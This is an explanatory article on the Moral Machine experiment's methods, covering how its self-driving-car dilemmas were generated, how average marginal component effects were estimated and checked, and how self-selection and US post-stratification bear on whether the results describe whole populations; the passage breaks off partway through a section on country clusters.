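# How the Moral Machine experiment measured moral preferences: randomized dilemmas, AMCE estimates and post-stratification

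## The Moral Machine and how it generated its dilemmas

The Moral Machine was a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes had failed and someone had to die. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab launched it on June 23, 2016, as a companion survey to a paper on the ethics of such cars published in *Science* that day, and the site crashed half an hour later. Its developers, Awad and Dsouza, write in *Inside the Moral Machine* that they modeled it on personality quizzes so that people would share it. In October 2016 it twice reached the front page of Reddit, and YouTubers filmed themselves struggling with the choices. The researchers wanted carmakers and lawmakers to know what the public expects of self-driving cars before settling on rules. Awad and Dsouza stress that the researchers meant to give a public debate some facts to start from and did not propose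 to train real vehicles on the answers.

The site had four modes, and the research data come from the one named Judge. In this mode, visitors saw two pictures of the same accident, one with the car staying on course and one with it swerving, and clicked on the outcome they found preferable. Each outcome killed one group and spared the other. The site served these dilemmas in sessions of 13, and visitors could play as many sessions as they liked or leave partway through one. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), published in *Nature*, reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, made by about 2.3 million self-selected volunteers.

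### Nine attributes in one experiment

Earlier surveys had mostly tested one preference at a time, or a simple combination of two or three: many lives against few, the young against the elderly, pedestrians who cross legally against jaywalkers. The Moral Machine tested nine at once using a conjoint design, in which respondents choose between descriptions ("profiles") that differ at random on several features. For example, a political scientist might show people pairs of invented candidates whose age, gender, education and income vary independently, and ask for a vote on each pair. The votes together show how much each feature counts, so respondents don't have to state this themselves.

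In the Moral Machine, a profile is one side of a dilemma. Its features are its attributes, and the values that an attribute can take are its levels. Six attributes describe the characters at risk:

- species (humans or pets)
- number (more or fewer)
- age (young or elderly)
- gender (female or male)
- fitness (fit or large)
- social status (higher or lower)

The other three describe the accident: whether a group dies because the car stays on course or swerves, whether its members are passengers or pedestrians, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally or illegally.

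The experiment's design called for a viral website because it needed a very large sample. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues explain in *Reply to*, their answer to a critique by Bigman and Gray, that the sample a survey needs grows exponentially with every added dimension, so typical surveys include only a few. Nine attributes with two levels each make 512 combinations, and specifying the characters in each group raises the count into the millions. The researchers also wanted to compare countries, which multiplies the required sample again. In the 2018 paper, they judge that testing a nine-factor design on representative samples in hundreds of countries "would verge on impossible."

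The exponential growth in possible dilemmas is a reason to collect a very large number of answers if the aim is to learn how the attributes act in combination. Estimating the average effect of a single attribute takes far fewer, because every dilemma that sets young against old is informative about age, whatever else varies. A conventional survey panel could plausibly have estimated nine averages for one country. The stronger case for a website that anybody could play is that it allowed comparisons between countries.

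### Building a dilemma

Each session had 13 dilemmas, and their order varied between sessions. Twelve focused on the six character attributes, with two dilemmas for each. The other was fully random, with one to five characters of any kind on each side.

The generator used 20 characters. Eighteen were human: a man, a woman, an elderly man, an elderly woman, a boy, a girl, a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a large man, a large woman, a male and a female athlete, a male and a female executive, a male and a female doctor, a homeless person and a criminal. The other two were a dog and a cat. For each character attribute, the generator had a separate rule for choosing the characters on the two sides of a dilemma. The supplement to the 2018 paper by Awad and colleagues gives these rules in full.

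| Attribute | What the two sides hold | Distinct combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Species | One to five pets against as many humans of any kind | 193,038 |
| Social status | Homeless people, criminals or ordinary adults, each facing a character of higher status (an ordinary adult, an executive, a doctor or a pregnant woman) | 58,547 |
| Gender | Female characters against their male counterparts | 791 |
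| Age | Children or adults, each facing an older character of the same gender (an adult or an elderly person) | 461 |
| Fitness | Large people or ordinary adults, each facing a fitter character of the same gender (an ordinary adult or an athlete) | 461 |
| Number | One to four characters against an identical group plus extra characters, up to five in all | 1,168,629 |
| All six | | 1,421,927 |

A gender dilemma shows the whole procedure.

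1. The program draws a group size from 1 to 5. Say it draws 3.
2. It then draws three matched pairs from a list of seven: woman and man, elderly woman and elderly man, girl and boy, large woman and large man, and the female and male executive, athlete and doctor. The same pair may come up more than once. Say it draws the doctors twice and the children once. Two female doctors and a girl now face two male doctors and a boy.
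3. It assigns the car's default course. Say the female group is in the car's path, so that they die if the car does nothing and the male group dies if it swerves.
4. It assigns positions. Either group could be riding in the car, in which case a concrete barrier stands where the crash would kill them. Say instead that both groups are on foot, on the two halves of a crossing with an island in the middle.
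5. It assigns the signals. Say the female group has a green light. The male group then has a red one.

The site used these settings to draw the scene and randomly chose which outcome to show on the left. It played a short animation between dilemmas to let visitors clear their minds. A button opened a written description for anyone who could not make out the icons.

A visitor who spares the female group in this example might care about gender or might be punishing the people who walked on red, and one answer cannot show which. Over many dilemmas, however, male groups cross on red as often as female groups, so any remaining average preference for female characters is an effect of gender. Matching the characters in pairs similarly separates gender from the characters' roles, since a female doctor always faces a male doctor and never a male criminal.

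The count of 791 follows from step 2. Choosing *n* pairs from a list of seven, with repeats allowed and order ignored, gives C(*n* + 6, *n*) possible groups. That is 7 for one pair and 28, 84, 210 and 462 for two to five pairs, which add up to 791. Each combination can appear in 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 settings. Either group can be the one in the car's path (2 possibilities). The female group can be in the car, the male group can, or both can be on foot (3). The crossing can have no signals, or signals in one of two arrangements (3). Multiplying all 1,421,927 character combinations by 18 gives 25,594,686 dilemmas, the "26 million" that accounts of the project often mention.

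Number dilemmas make up about 82% of the possible dilemmas and gender dilemmas less than 0.1%, yet each session contained two of each. If the 39.61 million decisions followed this designed mix, about 6 million concerned number and another 6 million concerned gender. That would leave at least 70% of the roughly 21 million possible number dilemmas never shown, but cover each of the 14,238 possible gender dilemmas more than 400 times on average. The experiment therefore provided little information about most individual dilemmas and had to rely on averages across them.

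The rules also determine what some of the attributes mean. In a number dilemma, the larger group contains an exact copy of the smaller one, so a visitor never has to weigh three elderly people against two children. This is about the easiest version of the choice between many and few. The extra characters come from the full list of 20, so the larger group can be a man and a cat, and the smaller group a man alone. The social status attribute is too broad, because its dilemmas mix wealth, profession, crime and pregnancy. For the 2018 paper, the researchers narrowed the analysis of status to homeless people against executives.

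### What the generator ruled out

Fully random generation would have produced some absurd accidents, so the generator excluded certain pairings. In every dilemma, one group dies if the car stays on course and the other dies if it swerves. The generator never paired two outcomes of staying on course, because doing nothing cannot lead to two different outcomes. A choice between two different swerves is conceivable, but Awad and colleagues excluded it because a car can always do nothing.

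No dilemma sets passengers against other passengers. That would require a second self-driving car, and the researchers left the game theory of two cars deciding at once to future work. Passengers also have no legal status, because only pedestrians decide when to cross. When one group is in the car, any crossing signal therefore applies only to the other group, and the analysis has to account for this when it compares passengers with pedestrians.

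The most consequential restriction is that the two groups are always opposites, such as female against male, younger against older, or humans against pets. This is unavoidable for number, since a group can be larger only in comparison with a smaller one. Awad and colleagues defend the rule for age, fitness and status by treating the levels as relative, so that "young" means "younger than the other side." They concede that this defense does not apply to gender and species, since a car could have to choose between two groups of men or two groups of pets. Late in the project they added a small share of dilemmas between similar groups, for every character attribute except number, but they left these out of the main results. The published effects therefore apply only to accidents in which the two groups differ on the attribute in question.

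The generator also produced more dilemmas without crossing signals than with them. Awad and colleagues correct for this imbalance by weighting, but they give no reason for it. One plausible reason is that their comparison of passengers with pedestrians uses only dilemmas without signals, so having more of them would make that estimate more precise.

### Why these nine attributes

Another criticism, from Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, is that the list of attributes seems to lack scientific grounding. It is unclear to them how the researchers chose the attributes, and therefore what participants were thinking. They give the example of sparing children, which people might do because children seem vulnerable and less able to get out of the way, or because they believe everyone has a right to a certain number of years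 of life (the "fair innings" view). Gros and colleagues add that the random comparisons make it hard to see how each attribute influenced a decision, and that participants could not propose attributes of their own.

The Moral Machine team gave reasons for its choice of factors, though some were stronger than others. In *Moral Machine*, the master's thesis that documents the site's design, Awad (2017) starts by noting that earlier work had covered only a few of the factors that might matter. For the choice between staying and swerving, he cites an experiment by Shallow and colleagues in which people strongly preferred harm by omission to harm by action. For traffic law, he asks whether a jaywalker is the moral equal of a pedestrian who waits for the signal, and whether a passenger should die for people who ignored a red light. For age, gender, fitness and status, he asks only whether they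 enter into such decisions, to the extent that they can be determined and affect a person's perceived chance of survival or value to society. He gives no reason in that passage for including pets.

*Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, a later article by the team in Behavioral Scientist, traces the approach to the trolley problem, the philosopher Philippa Foot's 1967 thought experiment about diverting a runaway trolley from five people toward one. Psychologists have long varied the number of victims, their characteristics and the chain of events in that story to see which changes alter people's judgments, and the Moral Machine applied this method to cars. The team acknowledges in the article that it left out some relevant factors. It deliberately excluded dilemmas involving a visitor's own relatives, and the 2018 paper cites the researchers' earlier work, which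 had found no strong effect of such ties.

All this makes each of the nine a reasonable candidate, except perhaps pets. But it does not explain why the list stops there, and Gros and colleagues are right about that. To address this, they derived a starting set of 11 attributes from biomedical ethics and moral psychology, then had 100 participants rate them and suggest others. This added environmental harm and energy efficiency, neither of which would matter much in a brake failure. The participants were also all between 18 and 34, so the opinions that shaped the revised list came from a narrow age range.

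The complaint about random comparisons is weaker, because randomization lets a conjoint design separate the effect of age from the effect of a red light. But randomization cannot reveal why people chose as they did, and the example of the children shows why that could matter. The preference for sparing children would extend to adults in wheelchairs if it came from concern for the vulnerable, but not if it came from the "fair innings" view that people who have had less of their lives should take priority.

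## The average marginal component effect: what the nine numbers measure

Although randomization cannot explain why people chose as they did, it lets researchers put a number on how much each attribute mattered. In 2014 the political scientists Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, defined the number that the Moral Machine team later used, the average marginal component effect (AMCE). It is the change in the probability that people choose a profile when one attribute of that profile switches level, averaged over everything else that varies. In the Moral Machine, choosing a profile means sparing that group. For age, the definition comes to:

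AMCE = Σ [P(spared | young, *s*) − P(spared | elderly, *s*)] × P(*s*)

Here *s* is one complete setting, which includes the signal, the car's default course and the group on the other side. In one setting, for example, two people are crossing on green in the car's path. The formula takes the probability that respondents spare these two when they are young and subtracts the probability when they are elderly but otherwise the same. It then averages this difference over all settings, weighting each by how often it occurs. The result lies between −1 and +1, and 0 means that, on average, respondents are equally likely to spare a group with either level.

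The definition of an AMCE includes the weights P(*s*), so it is an average over a particular mix of accidents, and the same people's choices could give a different number with a different mix. Hainmueller and colleagues warn that researchers could exaggerate an effect by choosing the weights badly, and recommend weighting all combinations equally unless there is a strong reason not to.

### From clicks to estimates

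Awad and colleagues split every dilemma into two rows of data, one for each group. The outcome is 1 if the respondent spared that group and 0 otherwise, and another variable records the group's level of the attribute, such as young or elderly for age. The AMCE is the slope from a linear regression of the outcome on the level. Because the attribute has only two levels, this slope equals the difference between their average outcomes.

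For example, 1,000 dilemmas between young and elderly groups produce 2,000 rows, one for each group. If respondents spare the young in 745 dilemmas and the elderly in 255, the averages are 0.745 and 0.255. The difference is 0.49, the published estimate for age. If a share *p* of such choices goes to one level, the AMCE is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. An AMCE of 0.49 therefore means that respondents spared the young in about 74.5% of these dilemmas, not that 49% of people spared them.

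The regression doesn't depend on a theory of how people decide, because the difference in averages estimates the AMCE whether they weigh every feature or follow a rule of thumb. Awad and colleagues cluster the standard errors by respondent because the two rows of a dilemma always mirror each other and one person's answers tend to be alike. Clustering allows for any correlation among that person's answers. For age, the standard error is 0.0008, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.488 to 0.492. This interval accounts only for chance variation, not for any differences between the volunteers and everyone else.

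From strongest to weakest, the nine worldwide preferences in Awad and colleagues are:

1. humans over pets
2. more characters over fewer
3. the young over the elderly (0.49)
4. pedestrians crossing legally over those crossing illegally
5. higher social status over lower
6. the fit over the large
7. females over males
8. pedestrians over passengers
9. staying on course over swerving (0.06)

The paper gives the values for age (0.49) and staying on course (0.06) and plots all nine in a chart, which anyone can reproduce from the published data and code. The order implies that the first two exceed 0.49 and that the five between age and staying on course lie between 0.06 and 0.49. An AMCE of 0.06 is close to an even split, with respondents keeping the car on course in about 53% of dilemmas. The estimate for the number of characters pools groups with one to four extra characters and is about the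 same as the effect of two extra characters.

### Four assumptions and how the researchers checked them

The method of Hainmueller and colleagues gives unbiased estimates under four assumptions:

1. **No carry-over.** Respondents would answer a dilemma in the same way whatever they had seen before it.
2. **No profile-order effect.** Swapping the left and right pictures would not change which group they spare.
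3. **Randomization.** The levels in a dilemma have no connection with how the respondent is inclined to choose, and every combination under study has some chance of appearing.
4. **Conditional independence.** Among profiles that share certain other features, the attribute of interest varies independently of the rest of the dilemma.

To check the first assumption, Awad and colleagues estimated the nine effects separately for each of the 13 positions in a session. The estimates were similar and had the same direction at every position. For the second, they compared estimates for profiles on the left and on the right and found little difference. The design should guarantee the third, but software can fail, so they compared estimates based on the intended proportions of each kind of dilemma with estimates based on the actual proportions. The two sets of estimates nearly matched.

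The check for carry-over would miss some forms of it. A visitor might spare women once and then keep doing so to be consistent, which would leave the averages at every position unchanged. This wouldn't bias the AMCEs much, but it would make individuals look more decided than they are.

Visitors saw a summary of their choices after each session and might have changed their behavior as a result, so the researchers repeated the analysis with only each person's first completed session. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, as they did when the researchers analyzed phone and desktop users separately. Visitors who opened the written descriptions showed stronger effects than those who relied on the icons, and Awad and colleagues think the published effects may therefore be too small. But visitors chose whether to read the descriptions, so those who did may have been more careful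 or had firmer views.

### Correcting for an uneven design

The surplus of dilemmas without crossing signals matters if signals change how much people care about another attribute. In an invented example, respondents spare the young in 80% of dilemmas without signals, 90% when the young have a green light and 55% when they have a red one. Weighting the three situations equally gives an average of 75%, or an AMCE of 0.50. If half the dilemmas had no signals and a quarter fell into each of the other two situations, the raw average would be 76.25%, or an AMCE of 0.525.

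Inverse probability weighting removes this distortion by multiplying each row's contribution by one over the probability of its signal status. In the example, rows without signals get a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and rows with signals get 1/0.25 = 4, so each signal status counts equally. Equal shares are a convention, since nobody knows how often real brake failures would happen at each kind of crossing.

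Three attributes needed a different approach:

- **Passengers and pedestrians.** Reactions to red and green lights would distort a comparison with all pedestrians, so the researchers used only the dilemmas without signals.
- **Legality.** They used only dilemmas between two groups on foot, one crossing legally and the other illegally.
- **Social status.** They describe this comparison as homeless people against executives. Elsewhere in the supplement, Awad and colleagues say that they dropped every dilemma with a doctor, a pregnant woman or a criminal, which would leave some ordinary adults in. They report that keeping the dropped dilemmas gives a similar result.

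### Whether the design was random enough

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ConjointNet*, object that the Moral Machine "did not follow a fully randomized design," which they say conjoint analysis requires. They are right about the design, but the requirement is too strict. Hainmueller and colleagues prove that a design can exclude some combinations and still give unbiased estimates, as long as researchers compare profiles only where the attribute was free to vary. In their immigration experiment, for example, only immigrants with at least two years of college could have highly skilled jobs such as doctor. The Moral Machine's corrections for signals follow the same logic.

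This answer doesn't fully cover the rule that the two groups in a dilemma are always opposites. The fourth assumption also requires an attribute to vary independently of the other profile, but in the published analysis a young group always faces an elderly one. The data therefore cannot show how young and elderly groups would do against the same opponents, as the AMCE's definition requires. Awad and colleagues argue that the rule narrows what the estimates mean but does not bias them. That is a fair defense if the estimates are read as head-to-head results, but the rule makes them larger than AMCEs from a standard conjoint design.

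For age, they are about twice as large. Suppose the generator had flipped a coin to decide whether each group was young or elderly. Out of 400 dilemmas, about 200 would set young against elderly, 100 young against young, and 100 elderly against elderly. If people's preferences stayed the same, the results would be:

| Dilemmas | Young groups spared | Elderly groups spared |
|---|---|---|
| 200 young against elderly | 149 of 200 | 51 of 200 |
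| 100 young against young | 100 of 200 | none present |
| 100 elderly against elderly | none present | 100 of 200 |
| All 400 | 249 of 400 (62.25%) | 151 of 400 (37.75%) |

If dilemmas between groups of the same age had the same weight as those between groups of different ages, the AMCE for age would fall from 0.49 to 0.245, because exactly half the groups in any same-age dilemma survive, whatever people think about age. Awad and colleagues expected the same halving for gender, fitness, status and species if they included similar pairs in this way. The effects of signals, swerving and being a passenger would grow, since those features would have more influence when the groups were alike. The effect of number would not change, since it has no similar pairs to add. Awad and colleagues left the similar pairs out partly to keep the nine effects comparable.

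### An average preference is not a majority preference

An AMCE can be positive even when most people lean the other way, if the minority chooses more consistently. Suppose that 40% of people always spare the higher-status side, while the other 60% spare it in only 40% of their dilemmas. The higher-status side is then spared 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 64% of the time and the lower-status side 36%, so the AMCE is +0.28.

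Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, criticize political scientists for overlooking this. They show that an AMCE can point in the opposite direction from the majority's preference, even if every respondent is rational. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2023), in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*, agree that the AMCE does not measure majority preference but defend it as a guide to elections, where it equals an attribute's average effect on a candidate's share of the vote. (All three researchers who defined the AMCE co-wrote this paper.) They point out that most voters are right-handed and might prefer a right-handed candidate if all else were equal, but that this would hardly ever decide a vote. Counting preferences would therefore make handedness look important, although its AMCE would be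 near zero.

The dispute is about which quantity is worth knowing. The reply by Bansak and colleagues is convincing for elections, because many election researchers study vote shares. It is less convincing for the Moral Machine, whose creators wanted to inform rules for cars. A lawmaker considering a rule that favors the young would want to know how many people support it, which the AMCE does not measure.

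The AMCE does, however, imply a minimum share of respondents who hold a preference. A respondent who always spares the young has an effect of 1, the maximum, so an average of 0.49 requires at least 49% of respondents to lean toward the young, assuming that everyone answers equally often. The share could be that low only if those respondents always spared the young and everyone else spared young and old equally often, so a majority very probably leaned toward the young. For staying on course, the minimum is only 6%. Directly counting the respondents who favor the young would be difficult because visitors answered about 17 dilemmas on average, and only two or three of those focused on age.

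The distinction also affects research on language models, which now uses the nine human AMCEs as a benchmark. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) interprets positive human AMCEs across demographic groups as "a common consensus," which averages cannot establish. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) measures how far the AMCEs of 75 model configurations are from the human ones, and finds that the distance falls by about 21% with each tenfold increase in model size. On age alone, a model that always gave the most common human answer, sparing the young, would be 0.51 away from the human value, slightly farther than a model that chose at random, which would be 0.49 away.

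### What the averages hide

AMCEs also average over situations. In the invented example about signals, the young are spared 90% of the time if they have a green light and 55% if they have a red one, but the AMCE of 0.50 suggests a single figure of 75%. Hainmueller and colleagues define a measure of such interactions as the difference between an attribute's AMCEs at two levels of a second attribute. Awad and colleagues looked for interactions by splitting their estimates according to the car's course, whether the group was in the car, and the signal.

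Those splits examine two attributes at a time. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, searched for more complex patterns in 15.2 million dilemmas between groups of pedestrians. Over 11,000 three-way interactions were possible, too many to test one by one, so they trained a neural network to predict people's choices and looked for cases where it disagreed with a simpler model. The simpler model added up a value for each character, with penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. This model did better on small samples, but the network overtook it as the data grew. Adding features to the simpler model for how the groups differed, such as by age or sex, closed much of the gap. The analysis also suggested more specific effects, including an "age of responsibility," which they confirmed in new experiments.

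Zhang and colleagues found that a neural network predicted 78.9% of choices correctly, compared with 71.9% for a linear model without interactions. This suggests that the attributes' effects on choices do not simply add up. The finding does not undermine the AMCEs, because they do not require additive effects.

Narrower analyses are more exposed to faults in the data. In one dilemma that Agrawal and colleagues examined, over 99% of 649 participants let the car kill a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive to save a dog and three cats. They treat the result as noise, but chance could not produce such a lopsided vote among that many independent people. The number of answers is also suspicious, because a typical species dilemma should have appeared only about twice. A software fault or repeated automated play seems more likely. A few hundred strange answers hardly affect an average over about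 six million species dilemmas, but they can completely distort an estimate for one combination of characters.

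## Who took part, and how the US sample was reweighted

The Moral Machine's respondents chose to visit the site, and about a fifth of them also chose to fill in an optional survey about themselves. All the data on age, gender, income and education come from this smaller group. Averaging over millions of decisions reduces the effect of a few hundred odd answers, but it doesn't correct for an unrepresentative sample.

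### Two rounds of self-selection

Visitors came in waves, which Awad and Dsouza attribute to international news coverage, fans of popular streamers, and users of Japanese Twitter and the Russian network VK. The site was only in English until November 2016, and the team added nine more languages by March 2017. PBS's *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians?* pointed out that large parts of Africa, South America, Asia and the Middle East are blank on the researchers' map of visitors' locations.

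The survey went online in October 2016, four months after the launch. Visitors who finished a session could answer questions about their demographics, politics, religion and attitudes to machine intelligence. Awad and colleagues analyzed 492,921 of these respondents, or 21% of the 2.3 million visitors. The other 79% included people who declined the survey, people who left partway through a session, and people who came only in the first four months, before the survey was online. Awad and Dsouza date the biggest surge of visitors, from Reddit, to early October, so the survey probably missed much of it.

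Other counts of the survey-takers differ. Nature Research's *Reporting Summary* (2018), a methods form published with the paper, lists 586,000 people with demographic information, while Kim and colleagues count 463,675 users in the survey data. Different rules for handling incomplete answers might explain the gap.

About 70% of the survey-takers were men, and most were in their 20s or 30s and had gone to college. Kim and colleagues say that most were under 30 and reported incomes in the lowest bracket, which suggests that many were students. Awad and colleagues apply the 70% figure to participants in general, but nobody knows the gender of the visitors who skipped the survey.

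Awad and colleagues re-estimated the nine AMCEs using only the sessions that ended with the survey, to see whether people who took it chose differently. The effects had the same direction and order as in the full data, and similar sizes, as in their check with first sessions.

This is good evidence that the second round of selection did little harm. However, the check compares survey-takers with the full data, which include them, so it slightly understates how much they differ from other visitors. At 13 decisions each, survey-takers supplied about 6.4 million of the 39.6 million decisions, or 16%, so the gap between them and other visitors is about 1.2 times the gap between them and the full data. The check can't detect bias from the first round of selection, because all the data come from people who visited the site.

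### Differences between respondents

A skewed sample distorts an average only if the over-represented people choose differently from the rest. Awad and colleagues tested whether they did by running a separate regression for each dilemma attribute. The outcome was 1 if the respondent made the generally preferred choice, such as sparing the female group, and 0 otherwise. Each regression included the respondent's age, gender, income, education, politics and religiosity together because these traits are correlated. Female respondents, for example, were more likely to be young.

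The largest differences involved gender and religiosity. The published paper reports that men were "0.06%" less inclined than women to spare females, and that respondents who were one standard deviation more religious were "0.09%" more inclined to spare humans. The percent signs are almost certainly a mistake. When the outcome is 0 or 1, a linear regression coefficient of 0.06 means a change in probability of 0.06, or 6 percentage points. The accepted manuscript has "0.06 percentage point" in the same sentence, so the error arose before the journal's final editing.

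The sample size supports the larger reading. The survey-takers answered about a million gender dilemmas, so the difference between men and women has a standard error of at least 0.1 percentage points. A gap of 0.06 points would be smaller than its own standard error and could not rank among the most notable results. An earlier manuscript lists more of the differences, which are as follows in corrected units:

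| Respondents | Choice | Difference in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Men compared with women | Sparing females | −6 points |
| Men compared with women | Sparing humans over pets | +9 points |
| One standard deviation more religious | Sparing humans over pets | +9 points |
| One standard deviation more religious | Sparing pedestrians who cross legally | −8 points |
| One standard deviation more religious | Sparing pedestrians over passengers | +6 points |
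| One standard deviation more religious | Sparing the fit | −6 points |

Awad and colleagues conclude that individual variations have "no sizable impact," which is hard to accept if these units are right. An AMCE equals 2*p* − 1, so a 6-point gap in the share *p* is a gap of 0.12 in the AMCE, twice the worldwide effect of staying on course.

Their other conclusion has stronger support. They split respondents by each characteristic, comparing, for example, men with women, the oldest quarter with the youngest, and the most religious quarter with the least. All nine preferences had the same direction in every group. The results for politics and religion need some caution because respondents answered the survey after the dilemmas, and the dilemmas could have influenced how they described their views. The researchers consider this risk low.

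These gaps limit how much reweighting can change the estimates. Raising women's share of the sample from about 30% to 50% would increase the AMCE for sparing females by only 0.024, which is the 0.2 change in share times the 0.12 gap between women and men.

### Post-stratification in the US

Post-stratification sorts respondents into cells, each a combination of demographic categories, and reweights them so that each cell's share of the sample matches its share of the target population. Awad and colleagues did this as a robustness check, and only for US respondents who had taken the survey. They did not reweight the nine worldwide estimates by demographics. The inverse probability weights in those estimates correct only for the mix of dilemmas.

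For the US population they used the American Community Survey (ACS), a large household survey by the Census Bureau. The 2012–2016 file has 15 million records. Four characteristics were available in both sources:

- **Age:** six ten-year bands, from 15–24 to 65–74
- **Gender:** male or female
- **Income:** five bands, from $5,000 or less to more than $100,000
- **Education:** five levels, from some high school to a graduate degree

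These make 6 × 2 × 5 × 5 = 300 cells. The researchers dropped respondents who gave an age outside 15–75 or chose "vocational training" or "others" for education. They then calculated a weight for each cell and reran the regressions with it:

weight = cell's share of the ACS sample ÷ cell's share of the Moral Machine sample

In an invented example with 100,000 respondents, women aged 55–64 with a high school diploma and an income between $25,001 and $50,000 make up 1.2% of the ACS sample but 0.1% of the respondents. Each of these 100 women gets a weight of 1.2 ÷ 0.1 = 12, so together they count as 1,200 people. Men aged 15–24 with some college and an income of $5,000 or less make up 1% of the ACS sample but 8% of the respondents. Each of these 8,000 men gets a weight of 1 ÷ 8 = 0.125, so together they count as 1,000 people.

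Suppose the women spare female groups 64% of the time and the men 54%. Without weights, respondents in the two cells together spare female groups about 54% of the time, for an AMCE of 0.08. With weights, the share is about 59% and the AMCE is 0.19. The weighted estimate is less precise because it depends heavily on 100 women. Under the standard formula for the precision lost to unequal weights, these 8,100 people provide about as much information as 333 equally weighted ones.

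Twenty of the 300 cells had no Moral Machine respondents to weight, so the researchers discarded them. These cells held less than 4% of the ACS sample. The omission matters little, because an AMCE of 0.49 for age would fall only to about 0.43 even if everyone in those cells always spared the elderly.

Reweighting left the direction and order of the effects unchanged, except for the preference for pedestrians over passengers, the second smallest. The five strongest effects changed only slightly. (The chart of these results is Extended Data Fig. 7 in the published paper, although the supplement calls it Fig. 9.)

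The result shows that the surplus of young men among US survey-takers did not create the strong preferences. It cannot rule out that the sample's religious or political makeup did, because the researchers had no ACS figures for religiosity or politics. This is a substantial gap, since religiosity was among the characteristics most strongly related to people's choices.

### The assumption within each cell

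Reweighting changes how much each demographic cell counts but not the answers in it, so it works only if people who took part make the same choices, on average, as people in the same cell who did not. Awad and colleagues call this "a strong assumption" and acknowledge that the analysis cannot establish what a representative sample would have shown.

The way visitors found the site suggests how the assumption could fail. Awad and Dsouza describe YouTubers who worked out rules for the dilemmas on camera. Of two 20-year-old men with the same income and education, one might have watched a favorite YouTuber argue that the car should always protect people who obey the signal, then visited the site and applied that rule. The other might never have heard of the Moral Machine and, if asked, would mostly try to save the larger group. Both men belong to the same cell, so the first man's answers stand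 in for the second man's, whatever weight the cell has.

The problem could be worse in cells with large weights. A 60-year-old woman who plays a viral game about driverless cars may be less typical of her cell than a 20-year-old man who plays it is of his. If her cell has a weight of 12, any unusual views she holds count 12 times.

### Why a large sample does not cure selection

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng has derived a formula for the damage that selection can do. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows that the difference between a sample average and the true population average is always the product of three terms:

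error = ρ × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × σ

Here *f* is the fraction of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the answers across the population, and ρ is the correlation between taking part and giving a particular answer, calculated over the whole population, including people who never took part. Random sampling keeps ρ close to zero because it gives people with different opinions the same chance of being in the sample, which a website open to anyone doesn't guarantee. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds however people came to take part, provided their answers are recorded accurately.

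The largest national group in the Moral Machine had 448,125 respondents. Awad and colleagues do not name the country next to this figure, but they list the US first among the countries with the most respondents, so it is almost certainly the US count. With about 250 million American adults, *f* is 0.0018 and the middle term is 23.6. For a choice that divides the population evenly, σ is 0.5. If ρ is 0.005, the error is:

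0.005 × 23.6 × 0.5 = 0.059

The sample would therefore show about 56% or 44% where the truth is 50%. A population with no preference would appear to have an AMCE of 0.12 in one direction or the other. This error of about 6 percentage points would be 40 times the usual 95% margin of error for this many people, which is about 0.15 points. A simple random sample of about 72 people would typically be as accurate.

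A correlation of 0.005 can arise without extreme selection, for example if 20 of every 10,000 people who favor one option took part, against 16 of every 10,000 who favor the other. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 for people's willingness to report a vote for Donald Trump in a large 2016 election survey. He calculated that, with a correlation of that size, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, are about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

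Nobody has measured ρ for the Moral Machine, and the election figure may not apply to it. In Meng's example, where 1% of the population takes part, the election figure produces an error of only 2.5 points. If selection into the Moral Machine also shifted shares by 2.5 points, ρ would be about 0.002, and the error would still be about 17 times the usual margin.

More visitors would not necessarily reduce the error. If a second wave had the same 20-to-16 imbalance as the first, the error would stay at about 6 points while the margin of error shrank. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Post-stratification can remove the part of the imbalance that comes from age, gender, income and education, but not the part that remains among people in the same demographic cell.

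This matters more when a preference is weak. Suppose that Americans in the sample chose as the worldwide sample did and that ρ is 0.005. Respondents spared the young in about 74.5% of age dilemmas, so an error of 5 or 6 points would still leave a large majority of choices in favor of the young. But they kept the car on course in only 53% of dilemmas, so with an error of the same size, the population could in fact slightly prefer swerving.

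## Whether the results describe whole populations

The reweighting adjusted for only four characteristics and only in the US, so other evidence is needed to show that the results describe people who never visited the site. Awad and colleagues argue that their sample resembles the likely early adopters of self-driving cars, and that the differences between countries follow known cultural and economic patterns. They also advise policymakers not to treat the data as "the final word on societal preferences."

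### The early-adopter defense

Visitors to the site may differ from the general public, but Awad and colleagues suggest that they resemble the tech-savvy people who follow news about driverless cars. Such people are the most likely to have an opinion about the technology and to buy it first. In the supplement, Awad and colleagues call them the "population of interest" and treat the sample as representative of them, partly because reweighting every country would have been very difficult.

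This is plausible, but the researchers give no data on early adopters to compare with their visitors. They concede that the argument implies a population of interest that is only 28% female, which they say is hard to validate. The survey's questions about machine intelligence might have helped, but the researchers did not use the answers. The income data count against the argument. If many survey-takers were students in the lowest income bracket, they were unlikely to be among the first buyers of an expensive new kind of car.

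Early adopters are also too narrow a group for the purpose of "The Moral Machine experiment", which argues in its introduction that self-driving cars need acceptance from the wider public as well as from consumers. The cars will affect pedestrians who never buy one.

### Country clusters and correlations

Awad and colleagues located visitors by their IP addresses and calculated the nine AMCEs separately for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They converted the estimates to z-scores, which show how many standard deviations each country's estimate is above or below the average across countries. A clustering algorithm started with each country as its own group and repeatedly merged the two groups that would add the least variation within groups when combined.

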